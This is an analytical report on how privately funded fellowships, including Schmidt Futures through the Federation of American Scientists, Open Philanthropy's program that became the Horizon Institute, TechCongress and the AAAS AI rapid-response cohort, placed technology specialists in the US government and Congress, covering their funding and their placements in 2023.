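On March 28, 2022, Alex Thompson reported in *Politico* that money from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was helping to pay people in the White House science office. More than a dozen officials in the 140-person office had been associates of Schmidt, according to a passage quoted in *Biden's Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation* (2022), a page on the House Republicans' website. He helped to pay far fewer people. *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, a December 2022 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, put *Politico*'s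 finding at two or more employees.

The money came from Schmidt Futures, which Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, financed. Schmidt Futures calls itself philanthropic but is legally a limited liability company, so it could not sponsor IPA assignees. The Federation of American Scientists was eligible to sponsor them because it is a nonprofit. In 2021 the federation's Day One Project, which develops policy proposals, opened a "Talent Hub" that placed fellows in agencies and paid them from a pool of donations.

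Emails obtained by *Politico* show how this worked for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, summarized them in a letter to OSTP's director (Grassley, 2023). In August 2021 an OSTP official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff, who would join OSTP as a Day One fellow. After six weeks he became the office's acting chief of staff and the fellowship ended, so on Grassley's account the outside money covered only the period before his promotion. The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway Over White House Science* conflated the two jobs, reporting that Schmidt and his charity had funded the payroll of the chief of staff.

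OSTP's own general counsel at the time, Rachel Wallace, later filed a whistleblower complaint about potential conflicts of interest. Schmidt had large investments in the industries the office dealt with. Grassley's list included Google, the AI defense contractor Rebellion Defense and two other AI companies. (The office's director, Eric Lander, had resigned that February over a separate matter, a finding that he had broken the administration's workplace conduct policy, according to Scientific American's *Two Scientists Will Replace U.S. Science Adviser Eric Lander*.)

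Schmidt Futures responded on the day the story appeared. *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) said that Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors to the federation's fund, that a neutral party distributed the money according to agencies' needs, and that Schmidt Futures had no control over appointments or policy. It added that OSTP had used pooled philanthropic money for more than 25 years and kept full discretion over its hires. InfluenceWatch quotes a White House denial: "Neither Eric Schmidt nor the Federation of American Scientists exert influence on policy matters."

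The August 2021 email weakens the claim that the pool was neutral. If officials could name Schmidt Futures as the source of one person's pay, donors and posts were not fully separate. But the email does not show that Schmidt Futures chose Aidinoff or asked him for anything.

The Tech Transparency Project found further signs of close ties. Schmidt Futures had led the effort to set up the Day One Project, according to an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, and one fellow at the Education Department had the title "Schmidt Impact Fellow". Another fellow, posted to the General Services Administration, also worked for Schmidt Futures, and his name disappeared from the federation's website around the time of the *Politico* story. The watchdog also matched fellows' subjects to Schmidt's investments, but this is weak evidence of influence because he invested so broadly that many technology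 posts would match one of his investments. Neither its report nor Grassley's letter identifies a government decision that a fellow changed for Schmidt's benefit.

By December 2022 the federation had placed at least 24 fellows across the government. Most of the offices that the watchdog and InfluenceWatch list are outside the White House, including the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy and Transportation and the Federal Trade Commission, although the Washington Times (2022) reported that more than two dozen such jobs were in the White House. Few of the fellows appear to have worked on AI policy. The federation's 2021 report described at least six working on clean energy at the Energy Department and one studying immigration policy and AI at U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services.

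It is also unclear how the fellowship fits the rule that an assignee must already have a career job with the sponsor. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Impact Fellowship FAQ* (2023), the federation advertises a post, screens applicants and sends finalists to the agency, which chooses one. Most fellows then work as contractors for the federation, without employee benefits but with an extra $2,000 a month for health and living costs. A contractor recruited for one agency post does not seem to have both 90 days in a career position and a job to return to. The federation says it uses several hiring routes, including IPA assignments, so some of these contractors may have entered government another way.

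In January 2023, Grassley asked OSTP for a list of its IPA assignees, their agreements, and its communications with the federation and Schmidt Futures. The federation's program kept growing. Its tax filing for the year to June 2023, reproduced in Impala's *Federation of American Scientists*, reports 50 fellows placed in agencies. It also reports a Department of Agriculture grant to run a fellowship on food systems, so by then the government was providing some of the money.

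### Technologists on the government's own payroll

Three other programs recruited technologists for fixed terms with public money. The White House started the Presidential Innovation Fellows in 2012 with a first class of 18, and the General Services Administration later took over the program. The US Digital Service followed in August 2014, after a team of engineers repaired HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website that failed at launch. The service had roughly 200 staff by 2022, on terms of up to four years. (In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Department of Government Efficiency.) The US Digital Corps, a two-year program for people early in their careers, took its first class of about 40 in 2022.

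Nearly all of these people worked on government software and digital services. The first 18 Presidential Innovation Fellows worked on five projects, none of which concerned AI policy. One project aimed to help patients download their health records, and another aimed to make it easier for small technology companies to bid for contracts. The US Digital Service sent engineers, designers and product managers to fix systems such as those for veterans' benefits and immigration applications. The Digital Corps recruited for software engineering, data science, design, product management and cybersecurity.

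A few fellows in these programs used machine learning in their projects, but probably no more than a handful worked mainly on AI policy. This is an estimate based on the programs' stated purposes, because the programs did not classify their staff this way. The government paid these technologists itself, so their placements raised no question about a donor's interests. But an agency that wanted advice on regulating AI, rather than help with a failing website, had little to gain from them and more reason to accept a specialist paid by someone else.

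## From the Open Philanthropy fellowship to the Horizon Institute, 2021 to 2023

In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot was recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University, where he also led research on the AI workforce. He was meeting AI specialists who wanted to work on policy, but he was wary of hiring them because they had no policy experience. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

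Zwetsloot tried to advise these technologists and introduce them to people in Washington, but he knew of few programs to send them to. TechCongress placed people only in Congress, AAAS generally required a doctorate, and neither placed fellows in think tanks. Zwetsloot had a PhD in political science and had worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor, but he was not an engineer himself.

### Why Open Philanthropy ran it first

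Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no registered charity that could take donations, but he knew the staff of Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder. Open Philanthropy's money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship as a trial. According to Zwetsloot, the plan was always to move the program to a separate organization with several funders. In October 2021, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2021) announced that he would also take a research post at the think tank, working on the technology workforce and competition with China.

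Applications for the first class closed on September 15, 2021. Open Philanthropy announced the program on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Part of that movement prioritizes preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. The program's stated aim was to grow the community of people who work where US policy meets Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated work, especially in AI and biosecurity". Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks of the present.

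Open Philanthropy did not expect every fellow to stay in government. Some might take AI governance jobs at technology companies or effective altruist organizations, where knowing how policy gets made would still help. It also wanted "translators" who could move between researchers and officials, and between effective altruists and everyone else.

A few weeks before the deadline, Open Philanthropy answered readers' questions on the same forum. It said it was unsure whether it would run the program again, and that the most likely obstacle was a shortage of people who knew both Washington and Open Philanthropy's priorities well enough to evaluate and mentor fellows. Open Philanthropy focused on the United States because it considered the US government especially important to those priorities, and it expected much of the program's value to come from fellows who later worked in that government.

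Zwetsloot told *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* that he ran the project independently and that the relationship with Open Philanthropy, its funder, was "really hands-off" from the beginning. This is credible for daily operations, since a separate project team handled many of the readers' questions in 2021. But Open Philanthropy had a say in the program's purpose and in who stayed on. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its program officers, was responsible for the fellowship and answered questions about its purpose, and Open Philanthropy had to agree before any fellow could serve a second term.

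### Ten weeks of training, then a job search

The program had three tracks, for executive branch offices, Congress and think tanks. The fullest account of how they worked is *Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's application page for the second round of fellows, who would start work in 2023. Applicants could express interest in several tracks but had to choose one before the final stages.

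Fellows bound for agencies and think tanks trained for ten weeks while keeping their jobs or finishing their degrees. The course took about seven to ten hours a week, including reading and two or three evening sessions. Fellows also met for a remote weekend near the start and a weekend in Washington at the end. They learned how the relevant institutions work, practiced policy writing and analysis, and drew up a list of places where they might want to work.

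They then had two months to find a host. Program staff discussed the options with each finalist, coached them for interviews, introduced them to hiring managers and arranged conversations with current and former employees. But finalists were responsible for finding their own host, and anyone without an offer after two months had to leave the program. In the first round, all 15 finalists found a host.

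Initial placements lasted 12 months for fellows and six for junior fellows, who were recent graduates and could go only to think tanks. Each placement could be renewed once, for a total of up to 24 months for fellows and 12 for junior fellows. Zwetsloot said that a fellow could spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or an agency, or the reverse.

Fellows received $105,000 a year and junior fellows $70,000. Each also got $15,000 a year toward health care, up to $3,000 a year for professional development and, if needed, $3,000 to move to Washington. A full-year fellow at the standard rate therefore cost at most $126,000, excluding training and staff.

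Zwetsloot set the pay partly to select for people who would later accept a government salary. He wanted it to be high enough not to deter good candidates, but a much higher stipend might have attracted specialists who would return to industry when it ended.

Citizenship affected where fellows could be placed. The program could not sponsor visas, and noncitizens had little chance of getting the security clearance that many agency jobs require. Congressional offices may legally accept permanent residents, though some prefer citizens. Open Philanthropy expected think tanks to be the easiest placement for noncitizens.

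### The partner for congressional training

Fellows headed for Congress would instead train full-time in Washington for three weeks, starting in January or June 2023, and then interview with offices for three weeks. Their pay would begin with the training because they had to leave their jobs and move first. Open Philanthropy ran this track with an unnamed "institutional partner" that had trained dozens of people and placed all of them.

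The partner was almost certainly TechCongress. Its two 2022 classes began in the same months, January and June, and it had placed 74 people by the end of that year. AAAS is a poorer match because its orientation lasts two weeks in September and it had trained far more than dozens of fellows.

Later records support the identification. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists a $240,000 "Fellowship Grant" from Horizon to the TechCongress Foundation in 2023. That amount would have covered exactly one year of stipends and health allowances for two fellows, but it could also have paid for training a larger group. In January 2026, TechCongress held a three-week orientation for its own fellows and published a photograph of them with Horizon fellows at its launch event on Capitol Hill (TechCongress, 2026).

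The arrangement suited both programs. TechCongress already knew which offices wanted a technologist, and a new program would have needed years to build the same contacts. Offices would have had trouble distinguishing fellows from the second round from those TechCongress had recruited itself.

### What applicants had to show

Apart from seniority, Open Philanthropy said it would look in 2021 for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", evidence of "fit" for policy work, and some expertise or experience relevant to emerging technology, which it defined broadly.

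Applicants also had to explain how their "interests and plans align with Open Philanthropy's goals related to societal impacts of technology", in addition to submitting a personal statement and a short essay proposing one policy idea. A reader asked on the forum how the program differed from TechCongress and AAAS. Open Philanthropy replied that fellows would have much the same experience, but that it particularly wanted to select people who shared its focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity.

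The program required less technical background than its name might suggest. Open Philanthropy expected to weigh personality and communication more heavily than knowledge, because it thought it could teach someone how congressional committees work but could not easily change how they dealt with people. Someone from a health technology company could usually present that experience as relevant to AI or biosecurity, even if they had never built a machine learning system. A junior fellow might need only a few classes or a term paper.

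The second-round application page had no alignment test. Open Philanthropy now sought people who wanted to try a career in US policy and who either cared about the long-run effects of AI and biotechnology on society or had relevant experience or expertise. Under that wording, expertise could qualify someone who did not share that concern. The wording may have changed partly because the 2021 announcement was for forum readers who knew what "longtermist" meant, while the application page was for anyone.

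By 2026 the description no longer mentioned the long-term focus either. The call for the class of 2027, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), asks for demonstrated expertise in a technology and says the fellowship values "attitude, abilities, and knowledge more than formal credentials". Applicants answer written questions, do interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. Episode notes for *doing big things in policy its all white space*, a 2026 podcast with Zwetsloot, sum up the criteria as ambition and humility.

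Horizon still recruited among effective altruists, and the movement's main website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* with much the same wording. Agreement with a funder's priorities was an explicit requirement in 2021, but Horizon no longer advertises it. We can't tell from a public description how interviewers treat an applicant's views on AI risk.

All tracks now go through the same training. The class of 2027 will include senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience and will receive $190,000 or more. Fellows will receive $130,000 and junior fellows $78,000.

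### The fifteen fellows of 2022

The first fellows started work in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table takes the fellows' host offices from Open Philanthropy's grant page and their subjects from its separate set of biographies.

| Fellow | Subject | Host office |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa Einstein | AI | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Jess Rogers | Biosecurity | Defense Department, policy office |
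| Katarina Watney | Biosecurity | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Max Katz | AI | Senator Martin Heinrich |
| Julia Pan | AI | Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science |
| Di Cooke | AI | Center for Strategic and International Studies |
| Krystal Jackson (junior) | AI | CSET |
| Joseph Keller | AI | Brookings Institution |
| Matt O'Shaughnessy | AI | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
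| Hadrien Pouget (junior) | AI | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| Siddarth Srinivasan | AI | Brookings Institution |
| Michael Yang (junior) | AI | Center for Democracy and Technology |
| Aurelia Attal-Juncqua | Biosecurity | Center for Health Security |
| Shayna Korol (junior) | Biosecurity | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Jassi Pannu | Biosecurity | Center for Health Security |

Ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks, three to agencies and two to Senate offices. Seven of the ten AI fellows were at think tanks, so the program had only three AI specialists inside the government before 2023. TechCongress made 20 placements in Congress in 2022. Horizon's presence in Washington grew with its second class.

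Max Katz had a PhD in physics and had worked for the chipmaker NVIDIA, helping the Energy Department use its supercomputers. In Heinrich's office he covered technology and energy and supported the Senate AI Caucus. Julia Pan had a degree in cognitive science, had helped startups sell to the government and had been a paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission. Lisa Einstein came from Stanford, where she had studied for master's degrees in computer science and international policy.

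Six of the ten AI fellows had studied computer science, machine learning or physics. Others knew policy better than engineering. Joseph Keller had lobbied for the American Psychological Association and had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation. The class therefore included more than the kind of people Zwetsloot had struggled to hire in 2019, who had technical knowledge but no policy experience.

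The biographies also give some idea of what alignment meant in practice. Three fellows had worked at institutes known for research on long-term or existential risks: Cooke at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Pouget at the Center on Long-Term Risk and Pannu at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But Yang had researched algorithmic fairness and Jackson had organized for Data for Black Lives, interests more often associated with AI's present harms. Either Open Philanthropy applied the test loosely or it accepted people who could connect different concerns to its own. The biographies contain too little about the fellows' private convictions to show which explanation is right.

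Two fellows joined think tanks that had hired Zwetsloot. Jackson returned to CSET, where she had been a fellow, and Cooke joined the international security program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, as Zwetsloot had. These placements are unsurprising because the fellowship relied on introductions.

Some of the work was outside AI. Zwetsloot later named as a highlight a fellow in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. The fellow had helped run a federal program that sent out free COVID-19 tests and masks. Zwetsloot did not name the fellow, but Watney was the only member of the class at the Department of Health and Human Services.

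### Horizon takes over

The Horizon Institute for Public Service was formed in 2022 with Zwetsloot as executive director and Joan Gass as managing director. According to its first tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon screened applications for the fellowship that year. Zwetsloot and Gass each earned $33,750 in 2022. Gass earned about $135,700 the following year, so the two were probably on Horizon's payroll for only the last three months of 2022.

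People in the second round applied to Open Philanthropy in 2022 and went to their hosts in 2023 as Horizon fellows.

Horizon's founders came from a small circle around CSET. Its voting board members at first were Zwetsloot, Gass and Helen Toner, who worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. The return counted only one of the three as independent. Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer in Donald Trump's first term, had joined the board by the time of Horizon's 2023 return, giving it a prominent Republican connection. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and later the head of the RAND Corporation, was at one point on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

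By the end of 2023 Horizon had 11 employees and ran other programs besides the fellowship. It held a weekend event in Washington with Brown University's Pandemic Center for people considering careers in biosecurity policy, and it launched a career advice website in November 2023. Zwetsloot estimated that Horizon's talks, coaching and similar work had reached a few hundred people in about a year.

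### Who has paid for the program

Open Philanthropy funded the first class itself, committing $2,869,940 in January 2022, or about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows. The total covered grants to fellows, grants to some of their hosts and the cost of running the program. The amount per fellow is well above the $126,000 maximum that the second round offered for a year's stipend and allowances, and the difference must have gone mostly to hosts, training, staff and perhaps fellows' second terms.

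Open Philanthropy then gave Horizon launch grants. The largest, $11,837,990, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list of grants compiled from donors' tax filings, dates it to 2023. But Horizon must have had the money earlier, because it held $11.8 million in cash on December 31, 2022.

Horizon reported $11,937,990 in contributions on its 2022 tax return. This equals the Good Ventures grant plus $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a sister organization of Open Philanthropy, so Horizon began with no other donors.

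| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | $11,715,985 |
| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | $11,876,590 |
| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | $19,945,170 |

*The Chronicle of Philanthropy* reported in November 2023 that Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. This doesn't match Horizon's spending for either calendar year. It probably covers the 12 months from autumn 2022, when Horizon hired its first staff, and so includes less than a full year of payments for the second class. These figures leave out most of the cost of the first class, which Open Philanthropy had paid for separately.

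About 22 percent of Horizon's 2023 spending went to the older fellowship programs. Besides the TechCongress grant, Horizon gave $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, also as a "Fellowship Grant", and $150,000 to AAAS for general support. The federation already placed its own fellows in agencies, so it may well have handled the pay and paperwork for some of Horizon's fellows.

Grantable lists 11 donors for 2022 to 2024:

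| Donor | Total | Year listed |
|---|---:|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | $11,837,990 | 2023 |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7,527,232 | 2024 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6,451,344 | 2022 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3,398,603 | 2024 |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | $300,000 | 2024 |
| The Guardian of Angels Foundation | $250,000 | 2023–2024 |
| Giving What We Can USA | $104,741 | 2024 |
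| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $100,000 | 2022 |
| The David and Lucile Packard Foundation | $75,000 | 2024 |
| Maurice Amado Foundation | $25,000 | 2023–2024 |
| Morgan Stanley Global Impact Funding Trust | $5,000 | 2023 |

These grants total $30.1 million, more than the $29.4 million that Horizon reported as revenue from all sources over the three years. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation entry is the one most likely to be wrong. It does not fit 2022, when two other grants account for all contributions. It exceeds the $3.9 million in total contributions for 2023, and the grants listed for 2024 leave only about $1.5 million of that year's revenue unexplained. The entry may duplicate money recorded under another name.

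Without the misdated Good Ventures grant, the donors listed for 2023 gave $140,000, so about $3.8 million of that year's contributions has no identifiable source. *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as another supporter but did not report the amount it gave.

Horizon's 2024 donors are even harder to identify. The National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which supplied 83 percent of its revenue that year, both manage donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to the organization that manages the fund, known as the sponsor, takes the tax deduction and later recommends where the money should go. The sponsor reports the grant under its own name and does not have to disclose who recommended it. The money could have come from a range of new supporters or from one or two people, possibly including Moskovitz and Tuna. The tax filings therefore do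 not show whether Horizon became less dependent on its first funder.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable donations, encouraged others to give to Horizon. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, it described the work as "highly scalable", meaning that more money would produce more results without just replacing other donors' money. It based its favorable assessment on interviews with fellows and other people in policy. Horizon's accounts offer less support for the claim that more money would produce more results. Horizon took in $13.1 million in 2024, spent $5.2 million, and ended the year with enough in reserve for almost four more years at that rate of spending. It may have been saving for larger classes, but a shortage of donations did not limit it in 2024.

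### Horizon's policy on donors

Zwetsloot told *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* that Horizon's fundraising policy requires it to work independently of its donors. Horizon turns down money from prospective donors who seem to want to support the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. He added that Horizon takes no policy positions and leaves fellows and their hosts to decide what to work on. Horizon also accepts no government or corporate funding, according to a 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs, a website about grants.

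Horizon's ban on corporate money, like TechCongress's, does not cover wealthy individuals or their foundations. Its rule about influence depends on how Horizon judges a donor's motives. A donor who wants a particular clause in a bill would fail the rule, but one who wants more people in government who worry about the long-term effects of AI would probably pass, because that is not a specific policy outcome. Open Philanthropy had stated a similar aim in 2021, and critics later argued that its support created a conflict of interest.

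When Horizon started, it could not have met TechCongress's 25 percent cap on each funder's share, because all its money for 2022 came from Open Philanthropy's network. Zwetsloot acknowledged in late 2023 that the launch grants gave Horizon only some "runway" and that it now had to raise money from a wide range of sources.

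## How many fellows were in place when AI became a priority in 2023

During 2023, at least 22 fellows from AAAS, TechCongress and Horizon worked on AI in 15 congressional offices. Congress kept no public register of fellows, so this count relies on the programs' announcements and on reporters who questioned the host offices. The programs published too little to support a similar count for federal agencies, where AAAS alone had well over 200 fellows.

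### Every class that served during the year

The table covers the classes with fellows in office at some point in 2023, whatever their subject.

| Program and class | Congress | Executive branch | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AAAS, 2022–23 | 31 | 268 | 1 | 300 |
| AAAS, 2023–24 | 38 | up to 238 | not stated | 276 |
| TechCongress, June 2022 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| TechCongress, January 2023 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
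| TechCongress, June 2023 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Horizon, first and second classes | at least 6 | at least 4 | at least 10 | 35 |

AAAS appears twice because its fellowship year runs from September to August. Morgan State University's *Morgan State Graduate and Faculty Selected to Prestigious American Association* gives the split for the earlier class and places the 268 agency fellows in 19 agencies and departments. The one fellow elsewhere was at the Federal Judicial Center, the research and training body of the federal courts. Adding the two classes would count some people twice, since a fellow can stay for a second year. NSF, for example, listed an AAAS fellow in its environmental biology division for 2022–2024.

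It is not entirely clear whether the 276 includes the six AI fellows whom AAAS recruited late. Bordelon reported that AAAS added them to "more than 270" others, which fits either reading. If the 38 fellows in Congress include the six, AAAS had 32 ordinary fellows there, one more than the year before. That seems more likely than an increase of seven in the ordinary program.

The table omits TechCongress's January 2022 class because its terms were ending when ChatGPT came out. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation also had two technology fellows in the House in late 2023. One, with Representative Barbara Lee, was "presented by" Google, and the other, with Representative Bennie Thompson, by Facebook. Bordelon does not report whether either worked on AI.

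### Horizon's second class

Horizon's second class had 20 fellows, up from 15 in the first, and all of them found hosts. These numbers come from a Horizon notice reproduced in *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The notice does not give separate counts for Congress, agencies and think tanks.

The fullest account of where Horizon fellows worked in 2023 is a *Politico* article from that October, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that AI fellows worked in the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Richard Blumenthal, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Senator Todd Young had a biosecurity fellow with "limited involvement in AI policymaking", according to Young's spokesperson. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer,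 relied most on Heinrich, Rounds and Young for AI legislation. The article also reported that current or former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

This list mixes fellows from the first and second classes, though it is easily mistaken for a list of the second class alone. Max Katz, of the first class, had been with Heinrich since 2022 and had probably renewed for a second year. The Commerce Committee's fellow, whom the committee had hired full-time by October, was almost certainly Julia Pan, also of the first class. Two other fellows from that class had gone to executive agencies, Lisa Einstein to Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency and Jess Rogers, a biosecurity fellow, to the Defense Department.

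That leaves Rounds, Young, Blumenthal, the House Science Committee and the State Department as hosts that the first class had not used. Even their fellows could have come from the first class, after a year at a think tank. Most of the 20 new fellows must have gone to hosts that *Politico* did not name or mentioned only in passing, such as the RAND Corporation and CSET.

The six congressional hosts are probably close to the full number for 2023. About two years later, the Washington Examiner counted only 15 congressional placements by Horizon since it began, nine in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones.

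### TechCongress's twenty fellows

TechCongress' two 2023 classes are the easiest to sort because it published each fellow's office and subjects. Its *Where They're Serving* lists AI or AI ethics among the subjects of six of the ten January fellows. A seventh, Sophie Song, worked for Senator Ron Wyden on algorithmic accountability, which counts as AI work because it concerns the effects of automated decisions.

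TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) lists AI among the subjects of four fellows. It names only nine of the ten June fellows. The tenth, Sarah Abdulkerim, is on the program's alumni list, which places her with Representative Summer Lee but gives no subject. Victoria Anderson, another June fellow, was an AI researcher, but the Republican staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee gave her national security work. She is not among the four, though she would belong in a count of people who understood AI.

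In its June announcement, TechCongress also predicted 24 placements by the end of 2023, but the alumni list shows 20. TechCongress may have fallen short or counted extensions as new placements. However, the list's running total of 95 placements through the June class agrees with Bordelon's "nearly 100" that December.

Democratic offices took 11 of the 20 fellows and Republican offices nine. Fourteen went to the Senate.

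### Six AI fellows in two months

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, had the idea for the AAAS rapid response cohort. He still advised Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he asked Sudip Parikh, the chief executive of AAAS, whether the incoming class had any focus on AI. AAAS did not often build fellowships around a single issue.

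Mundie told Bordelon he had argued that AAAS took only one class a year, so if it waited, its next fellows would not start until September 2024 and Congress would have no specialists advising it in the meantime. He was wrong about Congress, since TechCongress alone had placed seven fellows on AI work that winter. His worry about AAAS was reasonable, because its ordinary fellows came from every branch of science.

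Parikh agreed, and AAAS hired much faster than in its usual year-long cycle. One of the six, Kiri Wagstaff, had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The timeline in Wagstaff's slides for a later talk (2026) begins on July 31 and includes a video interview on August 15, a job offer three days later and a flight to Washington on August 30.

AAAS also relaxed its entry rules. A master's degree with three years' experience, or a bachelor's degree with five, could replace the usual doctorate. The call invited scientists and engineers from a wide range of disciplines, and the cohort was accordingly mixed:

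| Fellow | Background |
|---|---|
| Cynthia Bailey | Stanford University |
| Serena Booth | Google; doctorate from MIT |
| Soribel Feliz | Microsoft, Meta and the State Department |
| Eoghan Stafford | Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group |
| Rebecca Voglewede | The deafness institute of the National Institutes of Health |
| Kiri Wagstaff | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oregon State University |

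All but Feliz had doctorates.

Wagstaff joined Senator Mark Kelly. The other hosts were Heinrich, Rounds, Wyden, Senator Bill Cassidy and the Senate Banking Committee. Bordelon says the fellows started in October, but *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a note by the law firm Akin dated September 5, names all six hosts and describes the fellows as already working there. The earlier date is more credible for the appointments because the note was published at the time. AAAS must therefore have found hosts for these six before its usual September orientation.

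### Who paid for the six

AAAS said that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together supplied about 35 percent of the cohort's funding. Mundie had written to friends, several of whom ran these companies, and the companies decided to give. He also gave what he called a "small amount" of his own money. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. Horizon contributed $150,000 of that from what Remco Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds".

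None of the five companies funded AAAS's wider fellowship program that year. Most of that program's money comes from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. Google and OpenAI were each making their first grant to AAAS. Julia MacKenzie, the association's chief program officer, said the companies could not influence the choice of fellows or offices. An OpenAI spokesperson said Mundie had not acted on the company's behalf.

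AAAS did not give Bordelon a total, but the percentages allow a rough comparison. If each fellow cost $130,000 in stipend, benefits and overheads, the cohort cost $780,000. The five companies would then have given about $273,000, or $55,000 each on average, and Horizon's $150,000 would have covered 19 percent. The average company gift would exceed Horizon's only if the cohort cost more than $2.1 million, or about $357,000 per fellow, which seems too high for a one-year science fellowship. Horizon was therefore probably one of the largest single donors, although one company could have matched it by giving much more than the other four.

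The AI places outlasted the emergency. Wood (2025) reported that AAAS chose six AI fellows for Congress from more than 230 candidates for 2025–26.

### Twenty-two AI fellows in fifteen offices

This table shows where the 22 AI fellows worked. It includes a fellow if the program or the host office named AI as a subject, even if the fellow worked mostly on other subjects.

| Host office | TechCongress | Horizon | AAAS rapid response | Total |
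|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (D) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (R) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sen. Ron Wyden (D) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sen. Bill Cassidy (R) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sen. Mark Kelly (D) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sen. John Thune (R) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sen. John Hickenlooper (D) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Senate Banking Committee | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
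| Senate Commerce Committee | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Senate Finance Committee | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Senate Homeland Security Committee | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| House Science Committee | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| House Select Committee on China | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rep. Jamaal Bowman (D) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **5** | **6** | **22** |

Seven offices had two fellows each. Of the six offices that took a rapid response fellow, only Kelly's had no AI fellow from another program that year, so Mundie's proposal mostly gave a second specialist to offices that already had one. These offices tended to host fellows regularly. Song was the fourth TechCongress fellow to work for Wyden, and Matthew Spence was the third to work for Cassidy.

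The count surely misses some AI work. TechCongress's June 2022 class was still in office in early 2023, including a fellow with Heinrich, but the alumni list doesn't give the subjects they worked on. The figures for the 32 or so ordinary AAAS fellows in Congress also don't show who dealt with AI. The count may also overstate the AI work of a few of the 22. The Commerce Committee's Horizon fellow worked largely on a 2022 law about semiconductors and science funding, which includes some AI research programs.

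Agencies had many more fellows, but little evidence shows which of them worked on AI. NSF listed three AAAS fellows in its computing directorate for 2023–24, two of them in the division that funds AI research. Horizon had at least one fellow, Einstein, at the cybersecurity agency. Fellows at about 18 other agencies and other people on IPA assignments may also have worked on AI.

### Most had applied before ChatGPT

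Only a minority of the 22 were certainly recruits of the AI boom.

| Stage when OpenAI released ChatGPT | AI fellows in Congress |
|---|---:|
| Already in office (Horizon's first class) | 2 |
| Probably applied, not yet in office (TechCongress January 2023, Horizon's second class) | 10 |
| Application date uncertain (TechCongress June 2023) | 4 |
| Recruited afterwards (AAAS rapid response) | 6 |

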